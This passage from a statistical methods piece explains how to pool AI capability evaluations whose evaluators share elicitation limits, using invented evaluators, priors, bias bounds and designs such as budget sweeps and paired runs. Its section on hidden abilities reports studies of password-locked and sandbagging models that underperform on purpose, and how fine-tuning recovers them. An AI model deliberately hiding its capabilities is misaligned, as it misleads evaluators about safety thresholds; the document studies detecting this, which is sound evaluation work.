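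However, a larger ω is not always more cautious. It raises the probability of exceeding 8 hours because 8 hours is above the central estimate. For a threshold of 2 hours, which is below the central estimate, raising ω from 0.25 to 1.5 lowers the probability of exceeding the threshold from over 99% to 74%. An analyst who widens the prior out of caution should first check whether the estimate is above or below the threshold.

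### Testing a conclusion without a prior

Some readers will reject any prior on the shared shortfall. Without using a prior, the analyst can show them how large the shortfall would have to be to overturn the conclusion.

Zou and Ding (2026), in *Bias-aware meta-analysis*, give a method for this that sets an upper limit on the size of the studies' biases but assumes nothing about their distribution. The method leaves the pooled estimate unchanged and widens the interval enough to contain the true value 95% of the time, even if every study has the largest allowed bias in the same direction. It treats evaluator-specific errors as part of the bias, so only sampling error is treated as random. For the six evaluators, sampling error contributes a standard deviation of 0.5/√6, or 0.20 doublings, to the average.

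If the evaluators' results are assumed to have no bias, the interval is 1 hour 31 minutes to 2 hours 38 minutes. If each result is allowed to be off by up to one doubling, the interval extends 1.34 doublings either side of the estimate, from 48 minutes to 5 hours 3 minutes. If each is allowed to be off by up to two doublings, it extends from 24 minutes to 10 hours 6 minutes. Zou and Ding recommend publishing a series of such intervals, together with the size of bias at which the result stops being statistically significant. In their reanalysis of eight trials of psychedelic-assisted therapy for depression, the patients' improvement remained significant until the bias reached 5.7 times a single trial's typical standard error.

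For an AI capability, the natural equivalent is the smallest bias at which the interval includes the threshold. Here, the conclusion that the horizon is below 8 hours holds for biases of up to about 1.7 doublings, or a factor of about 3.2. A developer who says the model is below the threshold is therefore claiming that the evaluators' shared conditions reduced its measured horizon by less than that factor.

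That claim needs evidence from outside the six results. Zou and Ding suggest comparing the critical bias with the distance between each study and the pooled estimate, but they acknowledge that this comparison cannot detect a bias shared by all studies. In the example, the furthest results, A and F, are 0.95 doublings from the average, which is below the critical bias of 1.7, so the conclusion would seem safe by this comparison alone.

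Zou and Ding also use a version of Cochran's Q to calculate the smallest bias compatible with the data, but this method too fails to detect bias shared by all the results. For the six results, it gives a smallest bias of zero.

The budget experiments provide a better comparison. At the rate for hacking tasks, the expected loss is two doublings, which would overturn the conclusion, but the loss of one doubling assumed in the main prior for software engineering would not. This answer is less complete than a probability without the likelihood of either case, but two people who disagree about the prior can both accept it.

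### What to report

The ordinary interval belongs in the report, provided the analyst explains that it is for the average result that evaluators like these would get under a one-million-token cap and without fine-tuning. Starace makes the same point about scaffolds, calling scores from a single scaffold "scaffold-conditional estimates". A reader who wants to know what people with modest budgets can do with the model may even find the ordinary interval the more useful of the two.

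Filled in for the six invented evaluators, the main entries would be:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | 80% time horizon that a motivated, well-resourced actor could reach with eight million tokens per attempt |
| Ordinary estimate and interval | 2 h (1 h 21 min to 2 h 58 min), under the evaluators' shared conditions |
| Adjusted estimate and interval | 4 h (58 min to 16 h 27 min) |
| Prior on the shared shortfall | Normal, mean 1 doubling, standard deviation 1, from three budget comparisons on hacking tasks, halved for software engineering |
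| Conditions shared by all six | One-million-token cap; no fine-tuning |
| Conditions shared by some | Simple loop (A, C, D, F); planner with raters (B, E); one submission (all but F); default prompt (A, C and, by assumption, D) |
| Shares of the variance | Shared shortfall 92%, evaluator-specific error 4%, sampling error 4% |
| Probability of exceeding 8 hours | 17%, or 4% to 26% for ω between 0.5 and 1.5 |
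| Largest bias that leaves the conclusion "below 8 hours" standing | 1.7 doublings |

If there is room, a report should give the shares of the variance more than one line. In the prior, the step from hacking to software engineering contributed a variance of 0.49, about 45% of the total and nearly six times as much as all the evaluators' own errors combined. From these figures, the reader can see that the estimate is imprecise mainly because nobody has measured the effect of the budget in the right domain.

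Each evaluator should also state whether the model was still improving when it reached the cap. McFadyen and colleagues check this using logs an evaluator already has. They subtract the score at half the cap from the score at the cap and convert the difference into points per tenfold increase in tokens. They call growth below 1 point weak. If a model had solved 37% of tasks by 500,000 tokens and 40% by a cap of one million, its growth would be about 10 points per tenfold increase, which is strong evidence that the cap was limiting its score.

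Evaluators can also share errors unrelated to elicitation, which need a separate entry. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) lists several. METR's published intervals come from resampling its tasks and attempts, so they cover chance variation in which tasks are in the suite, but not the choice of curve. METR found that reasonable alternative curves would raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%, or one doubling. Noise in the estimates of how long tasks take humans may also lower 80% horizons. METR's best guess is that correcting for this noise would raise them by about 20%, though it cannot rule out anything from zero to 50%. Six evaluators who used METR's curve and task lengths would share both errors. If the analyst gave these errors a combined standard deviation of half a doubling, the adjusted interval would extend by a factor of 4.8 in each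 direction instead of 4.1.

### Signs that a pooled estimate has ignored correlation

Most published estimates will not come with a table like this. A reader can often tell from a few details whether the analyst treated the evaluators' errors as independent:

- The pooled standard error, multiplied by the square root of the number of evaluators, equals the standard error of a typical single evaluator. For the six, 0.29 × √6 is 0.71, exactly one evaluator's standard error without the shared term.
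- The interval comes from resampling the evaluators or their tasks. Every resample of the six has the same one-million-token cap, so the effect of the cap never varies and cannot widen the interval.
- The text calls the results lower bounds, but the interval is centred on their average. The caveat itself is common. As Starace notes, Kwa and colleagues treat their published horizons as reasonable lower bounds, having spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and less on the others.
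- The analyst cites close agreement, a low I² or a reliable ranking of models as evidence that the estimate is accurate.
- The sample size counts attempts instead of tasks. Starace avoided this by resampling whole questions, so that three attempts at one question never counted as three independent results.
- The report names the evaluators but not their token budgets, scaffolds or submission limits, which leaves the reader no way to find out what they shared.

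## Choosing further tests that reduce the shared error

When ω is 1 doubling, the shared shortfall accounts for 92% of the variance in the six invented evaluators' pooled estimate. An analyst who can pay for one more study should therefore judge each option by how much they would learn from it about that shortfall. Suppose three options cost the same: a seventh evaluation with the same set-up, an evaluation whose shared error is unrelated to that of the six, and a set of paired runs. In the paired runs, an evaluator tests the model on the same tasks under both the old conditions and those the stated actor could afford.

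### What each option adds

The pooled estimate from the six evaluators has a variance of 1 + 0.5/6, or 1.083, and a standard deviation of 1.041 doublings. Adding a seventh evaluator of the same kind reduces the variance to 1 + 0.5/7, or 1.071, and the standard deviation to 1.035.

An evaluator whose shortfall is independent of the one the others share helps far more, even if it elicits the model no better than they do. Suppose the analyst is just as uncertain about the new evaluator's shortfall as about the shared one. The new result alone has a variance of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The precisions of independent estimates add, so the combined precision is 1/1.083 + 1/1.5 = 1.590. The combined variance is 1/1.590 = 0.629, and the standard deviation is 0.79.

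Paired runs help in a different way, because the difference between the two conditions estimates the shortfall itself. If they cut ω from 1 to 0.4, the variance falls to 0.16 + 0.083 = 0.243 and the standard deviation to 0.49.

| Next piece of work | Standard deviation (doublings) | 95% interval if the centre stays at 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.041 | 58 min to 16 h 27 min |
| Seventh evaluator, same set-up | 1.035 | 59 min to 16 h 19 min |
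| Seventh evaluator, unrelated shared error | 0.79 | 1 h 22 min to 11 h 45 min |
| Paired runs | 0.49 | 2 h 3 min to 7 h 49 min |

The standard deviation of 0.79 depends on the analyst using the right weights, 58% for the six evaluators together and 42% for the newcomer. An ordinary random-effects model would weight all seven evaluators equally, giving the newcomer 14% and leaving the standard deviation at 0.91. Complete independence is also hard to achieve. If half of the newcomer's shared variance came from a condition it had in common with the six, such as the lack of fine-tuning, the standard deviation would be 0.93 even with the best weights.

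To cut ω to 0.4, the paired runs must measure the shortfall with a standard error of about 0.44 doublings. One evaluator can achieve this. Its evaluator-specific error cancels out of the difference if it is the same under both conditions. With σ at 0.5 and separate tasks for each condition, the difference would have a standard error of 0.71. If the evaluator uses the same tasks for both, an easy batch raises both results, so part of the sampling error cancels too. A correlation of 0.62 between the two sampling errors is enough to lower the standard error to 0.44. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), which compares reasoning-effort settings on shared tasks, notes that paired tests are more sensitive than checking whether two intervals overlap.

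The calculation also assumes that the measured loss applies to the other five evaluators and that the new conditions remove nearly all of the shortfall. If a quarter of the variance in u came from the lack of fine-tuning, which a budget test does not change, even a perfect measurement of the budget's effect would leave ω at 0.5 and the standard deviation of the pooled estimate at 0.58.

Paired runs could also change a decision, which another repetition would hardly ever do. If they showed a loss of two doublings, the central estimate would rise to about 7 hours 10 minutes, and the probability that the horizon exceeds 8 hours would rise from 17% to 37%. If they showed no loss, the estimate would fall to about 2 hours 14 minutes and the probability to about 0.01%. A developer who adds safeguards when this probability exceeds 9% would add them in the first case but not in the second.

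Adding another evaluator of the same kind is better than measuring the shortfall when ω is below about 0.11 doublings. A seventh such evaluator reduces the variance by 0.012 whatever ω is, while a perfect measurement of the shortfall reduces it by ω².

### Tests that vary a shared condition

No practical test varies everything that evaluators share, so an analyst needs to know what each one leaves in place.

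| Design | What it varies | What it leaves common |
|---|---|---|
| Budget sweep | Token budget | Scaffold, prompt, lack of fine-tuning |
| Exchange of scaffolds | Scaffold | Token budget, lack of fine-tuning, any tool missing from both scaffolds |
| Paid outside teams | Scaffold, prompt, development time | Tasks; usually the lack of fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuning | Access to the model | Tasks, token budget, often the training examples |
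| Joint exercise by national institutes | Staff, languages, some settings | The test design |
| Retesting older models | Scaffold and prompt | Anything the later methods also lack |

In a budget sweep, the evaluator keeps raising the token budget until the score levels off. AISI is working to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether extra computation still lets a model complete harder tasks. These budgets may be very large for the newest models. Their scores on AISI's hacking tasks were higher still with more than 100 million tokens, and a recent model used up to a billion on MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. An actor-based target makes the sweep less expensive because it can stop at the actor's budget, which is eight million tokens in the invented example. The evaluator should also remove any turn limit or timeout. McFadyen and colleagues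 warn that such limits can make a score seem to level off when the model could still improve.

If evaluators exchange scaffolds, each one can test the model with both. This crossed design would separate a scaffold's effect from the skill of the team running it. If all six evaluators ran both scaffolds, the evaluator-specific errors would cancel, and the standard error of the difference between the scaffolds would fall from 0.61 doublings to 0.29 or less. The errors would not cancel if a team ran an unfamiliar scaffold badly, so each evaluator should provide instructions for running its scaffold along with the software.

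Paying outside teams to raise the score varies several conditions at once. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) describe two hacking competitions that their organisation, Palisade Research, opened to AI teams in March 2025. In one, teams had 48 hours to solve 20 challenges and competed for $7,500 in prizes. Palisade had set the difficulty so that its own planning agent would solve about half, based on its results on older challenges. That agent solved 14, but four of the seven AI agents in the competition solved 19. One of the four was Claude Code, which Palisade had only prompted for the task. An individual spent 17 hours designing another, and a start-up spent about 500 hours on a third.

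The other competition shows how one team's agents can share an error. Palisade's three agents solved 5, 3 and 2 of the 62 challenges, while an outside team's agent solved 20. About two thirds of the challenges required contact with external machines, which Palisade had not designed its software to handle. An analyst with only Palisade's results would have seen three fairly similar scores that were all far too low.

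Prizes do not always attract the most capable teams. Palisade invited nine start-ups that build hacking agents and none accepted, although another start-up entered uninvited. The competitions also ranked whole agents. To estimate one model's capability, an organiser would have to require every team to use that model. If the model was unreleased, its developer would also have to give the teams access.

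Retesting an older model can reveal losses that nobody listed at the time. Petrov and Volkov cite InterCode-CTF, another set of hacking challenges, on which earlier work reported success rates of up to 40% for GPT-4o. A later team reached 92% with the same model after five weeks of elicitation. The gain is roughly four to six doublings by the conversion that fits METR's software tasks, though that conversion may not hold for hacking. The five weeks of work may also have fitted the agent to this one public set of challenges, so some of the gain might not carry over to new ones.

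Evaluators can also test older models at any time, not just in the short window before a release. Before the new model arrives, a budget sweep of older models on software tasks, with the evaluators' own scaffolds, could remove most of the main prior's uncertainty about the change of domain and scaffold. At best, it would reduce ω² to 0.41 and the standard deviation of the pooled estimate to 0.70. The sweep would not show how much more the new model loses. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* proposes repeating capability tests as scaffolds and training methods improve, which would also keep such a prior up to date.

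Joint exercises may yield fewer independent results than they have participants. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines three exercises that an international network of AI safety institutes held between November 2024 and July 2025, and reports finding no later published one. It records separately who designed each test and who ran the models. This matters for pooling because an institute that runs another's test repeats any error in its design. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* describes the exercise on AI agents, in which Singapore led the tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the cybersecurity tests. The nine participants mainly wanted to improve testing methods, so their scores are more useful as evidence about test settings than as nine separate estimates of capability.

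### Fine-tuning and hidden abilities

None of the six invented evaluators could fine-tune the model, so giving even one of them that access would vary a condition they all share. Researchers test how well fine-tuning and other elicitation methods work on models in which they have deliberately hidden an ability. For example, they train a "password-locked" model to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. They can then supply the password to see what the model can really do.

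*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered the hidden ability, even when the demonstrations came from a narrow domain. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, also often worked, but somewhat less reliably.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set a harder test. One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities, and a second team had to identify those two. At first the second team could not train the models and relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. Many prompts, including irrelevant ones, raised the scores of ordinary models as much as those of the models hiding abilities. The team classified only one of the five models correctly.

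In the next phase the team could fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct demonstration of the tested task brought out the full performance of both models with hidden abilities. But the team ran out of time to try this on tasks that involved using tools, so it missed one of them. The researchers confirmed only afterwards that the method would have worked. A short testing window can undo the benefit of better access.

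Training on other tasks was less dependable. It helped with the model that hid its abilities broadly, but did almost nothing for the one that underperformed only on hacking tasks. Six evaluators who fine-tuned on the same general questions could all miss the same narrow ability. Training models not to refuse requests had worked on password-locked models in earlier studies, but it raised no scores here, so the helpful-only versions that B, D and F received may be poor protection against hidden underperformance.

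Fine-tuning can also raise a score above what the password unlocks. On the hacking tasks, fine-tuning on one demonstration raised the selective model's score by 35 points, while the password raised it by 13. The demonstration probably also taught the model something new or corrected ordinary under-elicitation. If the stated actor could fine-tune the model in the same way, the whole gain belongs in the estimate. Otherwise the analyst would have to remove the part due to new learning, and cannot tell from the score alone how large that part is.

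These results may be too encouraging. Both models with hidden abilities came from the same base model, and Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) adds a version in which training also changes the model's internal representations when the password is absent. Its authors assume that this makes the ability harder to recover.

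Fine-tuning can also miss abilities for more ordinary reasons. As Redwood Research points out, good demonstrations are expensive, and a handful may be too few. Human demonstrations may also teach a strategy that suits the model badly. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so an agent trained to work like a human might do worse. Reinforcement learning does not need demonstrations, but human graders cannot reward a better answer if they cannot recognise it. Evaluators who share demonstrations or grading rules would share these errors.

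### Taking the highest score

If evaluators could only underestimate and chance played no part, the highest result would always be the closest to the truth. That would be a reason to use the maximum instead of the average, as Epoch's index does with benchmark scores. For the invented evaluators, the estimate would rise from the average of 2 hours to F's 3 hours 52 minutes, and nobody would have to argue about a prior.

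The maximum has its own upward bias, because the highest result usually benefited from luck. With σ and τ at 0.5, the expected maximum is 0.9 doublings above the value the results scatter around for six evaluators, and 1.4 above it for 24. Without a shared shortfall, the maximum would typically overstate the horizon by a factor of 1.9 with six evaluators and 2.6 with 24. With a shared shortfall of one doubling, the maximum of six would be about right, but only because two unrelated errors cancelled.

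Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, analyse the same bias in a different setting, where someone picks the best of several AI models for each question. If L models are equally good and each makes G attempts, the highest average exceeds the true value by roughly

s × √(2 ln L / G)

where s is the standard deviation of a single attempt. The bias therefore grows slowly as models are added and shrinks as each makes more attempts. Using 21 models, 16 benchmarks and ten attempts per question, Fowler and colleagues found that taking the raw maximum overstated accuracy by 1.2% on average and by up to 8.7%.

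Two corrections have been proposed. One calculates the maximum for different numbers of attempts and extrapolates to an unlimited number, which is risky when there are few attempts to extrapolate from. The other fits a statistical model of how hard each question is and how good each AI model is at each topic, then takes the maximum of the fitted success rates instead of the observed ones.

For evaluators, the closest equivalent of the fitted model is shrinkage, which moves F's result to 2 hours 47 minutes. That is still the highest result, and it estimates what F would find with an unlimited number of tasks. The estimate is sensible if the differences between evaluators mostly reflect how well they elicited the model. But if F missed a reward hack, shrinkage would remove only part of that error. A more direct check is to rerun F's set-up on fresh tasks, since the luck that put F on top would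 not carry over.

An analyst who publishes a maximum should also report how many results it came from. *Model Capacity Frontier* (2026), a paper on social simulations that use language models, similarly recommends reporting the number of configurations and the number of repeats when comparing best results.

None of these corrections recovers what every evaluator missed, because a shared shortfall lowers the maximum and the average by the same amount.

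### A new method or another repetition

Mikhaeil and colleagues compare a field that kept repeating one method with a field that changed its method. In Many Labs, a psychology project, laboratories repeated the same experiments as closely as they could. In one experiment, participants spent a minute imagining a conversation with a stranger or a walk outdoors, then answered questions about their interest in Islam and in meeting Muslims. The stranger was Muslim in nearly all the studies. The early studies changed the estimate substantially, but the later ones hardly changed it.

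Card and Krueger's minimum-wage study changed the estimate a great deal because its result was surprising and its design was more convincing. Neighbouring counties across a state border tend to experience the same economic shocks, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the minimum wage.

Mikhaeil and colleagues measure how much a study teaches by combining the change in the estimate with the change in its uncertainty. For two bell curves, the measure is

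√((change in mean)² + (change in standard deviation)²)

For the invented evaluators, its typical (root-mean-square) value would be about 0.11 doublings for a seventh evaluator with the same set-up, 0.72 for one with an unrelated shared error, and 1.07 for the paired runs. The analyst should therefore expect to learn about ten times as much from the paired runs as from another evaluator with the same set-up.

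Learning more can widen an interval. In one of the simulations by Mikhaeil and colleagues, researchers trust a method for ten studies and then discover that it may be biased, so their uncertainty increases even as a better method arrives. The same could happen to an analyst who left the shared shortfall out of the model and then saw scores keep rising in a budget sweep. The analyst would have to widen the original interval, which was too narrow because it ignored the shortfall.

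### Comparability and independence

A common protocol makes results easier to interpret. If every evaluator chooses a different scaffold, budget and prompt, nobody can tell which choice caused a disagreement, and an apparent trend across models may come from changes in testing. McFadyen and colleagues complain that evaluators' set-ups are seldom similar enough to separate these causes. But they also point out that comparability does not guarantee full elicitation, since one protocol can under-elicit every model tested with it.

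Whether comparability or reducing the shared error matters more should depend on the purpose of the estimate. A common protocol is usually better for ranking models of the same generation. But when a developer needs to know whether one model has passed an absolute threshold, a protocol that lowers every result is dangerous, and it is reasonable to accept some loss of comparability to find out how much the protocol lowers them.

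Evaluators can get much of the benefit of both shared and varied conditions if each runs a common baseline and then a varied arm, which is a second set of runs on the same tasks with one agreed change. In the invented example, the baseline could be the simple loop with one million tokens and a single submission. A could then raise the cap to eight million tokens, B could switch to the planner with raters, C could write its own prompt, and D could fine-tune the model if the developer allowed it. The baseline results would be comparable with one another and with those for earlier models. Each varied arm would give a paired estimate of how much one baseline condition lowers the score.

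Evaluators can make room for the varied arms by running fewer baseline tasks. If each of the six ran half as many, σ² would double to 0.5, but the standard deviation of the pooled estimate would rise only from 1.041 to 1.061 doublings. Without a shared shortfall, it would rise more, from 0.29 to 0.35.

Changing one condition at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination. The planner with raters may need a larger token budget before it does better than the simple loop, so B could find no gain from the scaffold and A could find only a modest one from the budget. At least one evaluator, perhaps F, should therefore change all the conditions at once and try to reach the stated level of effort by any means the actor would have. F's arm would estimate the whole shortfall better than adding up the separate effects, since some of them overlap. The other arms would help explain the shortfall.

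The evaluators should agree on these changes before they see any results. If each tried five changes and reported only the best, the scores from the varied arms would be biased upward in the same way as a maximum. When there is time for only one varied arm, the token budget is a practical thing to vary because changing it needs no new software. An evaluator can run each task once with eight million tokens and use the logs to estimate what the score would have been at one million.
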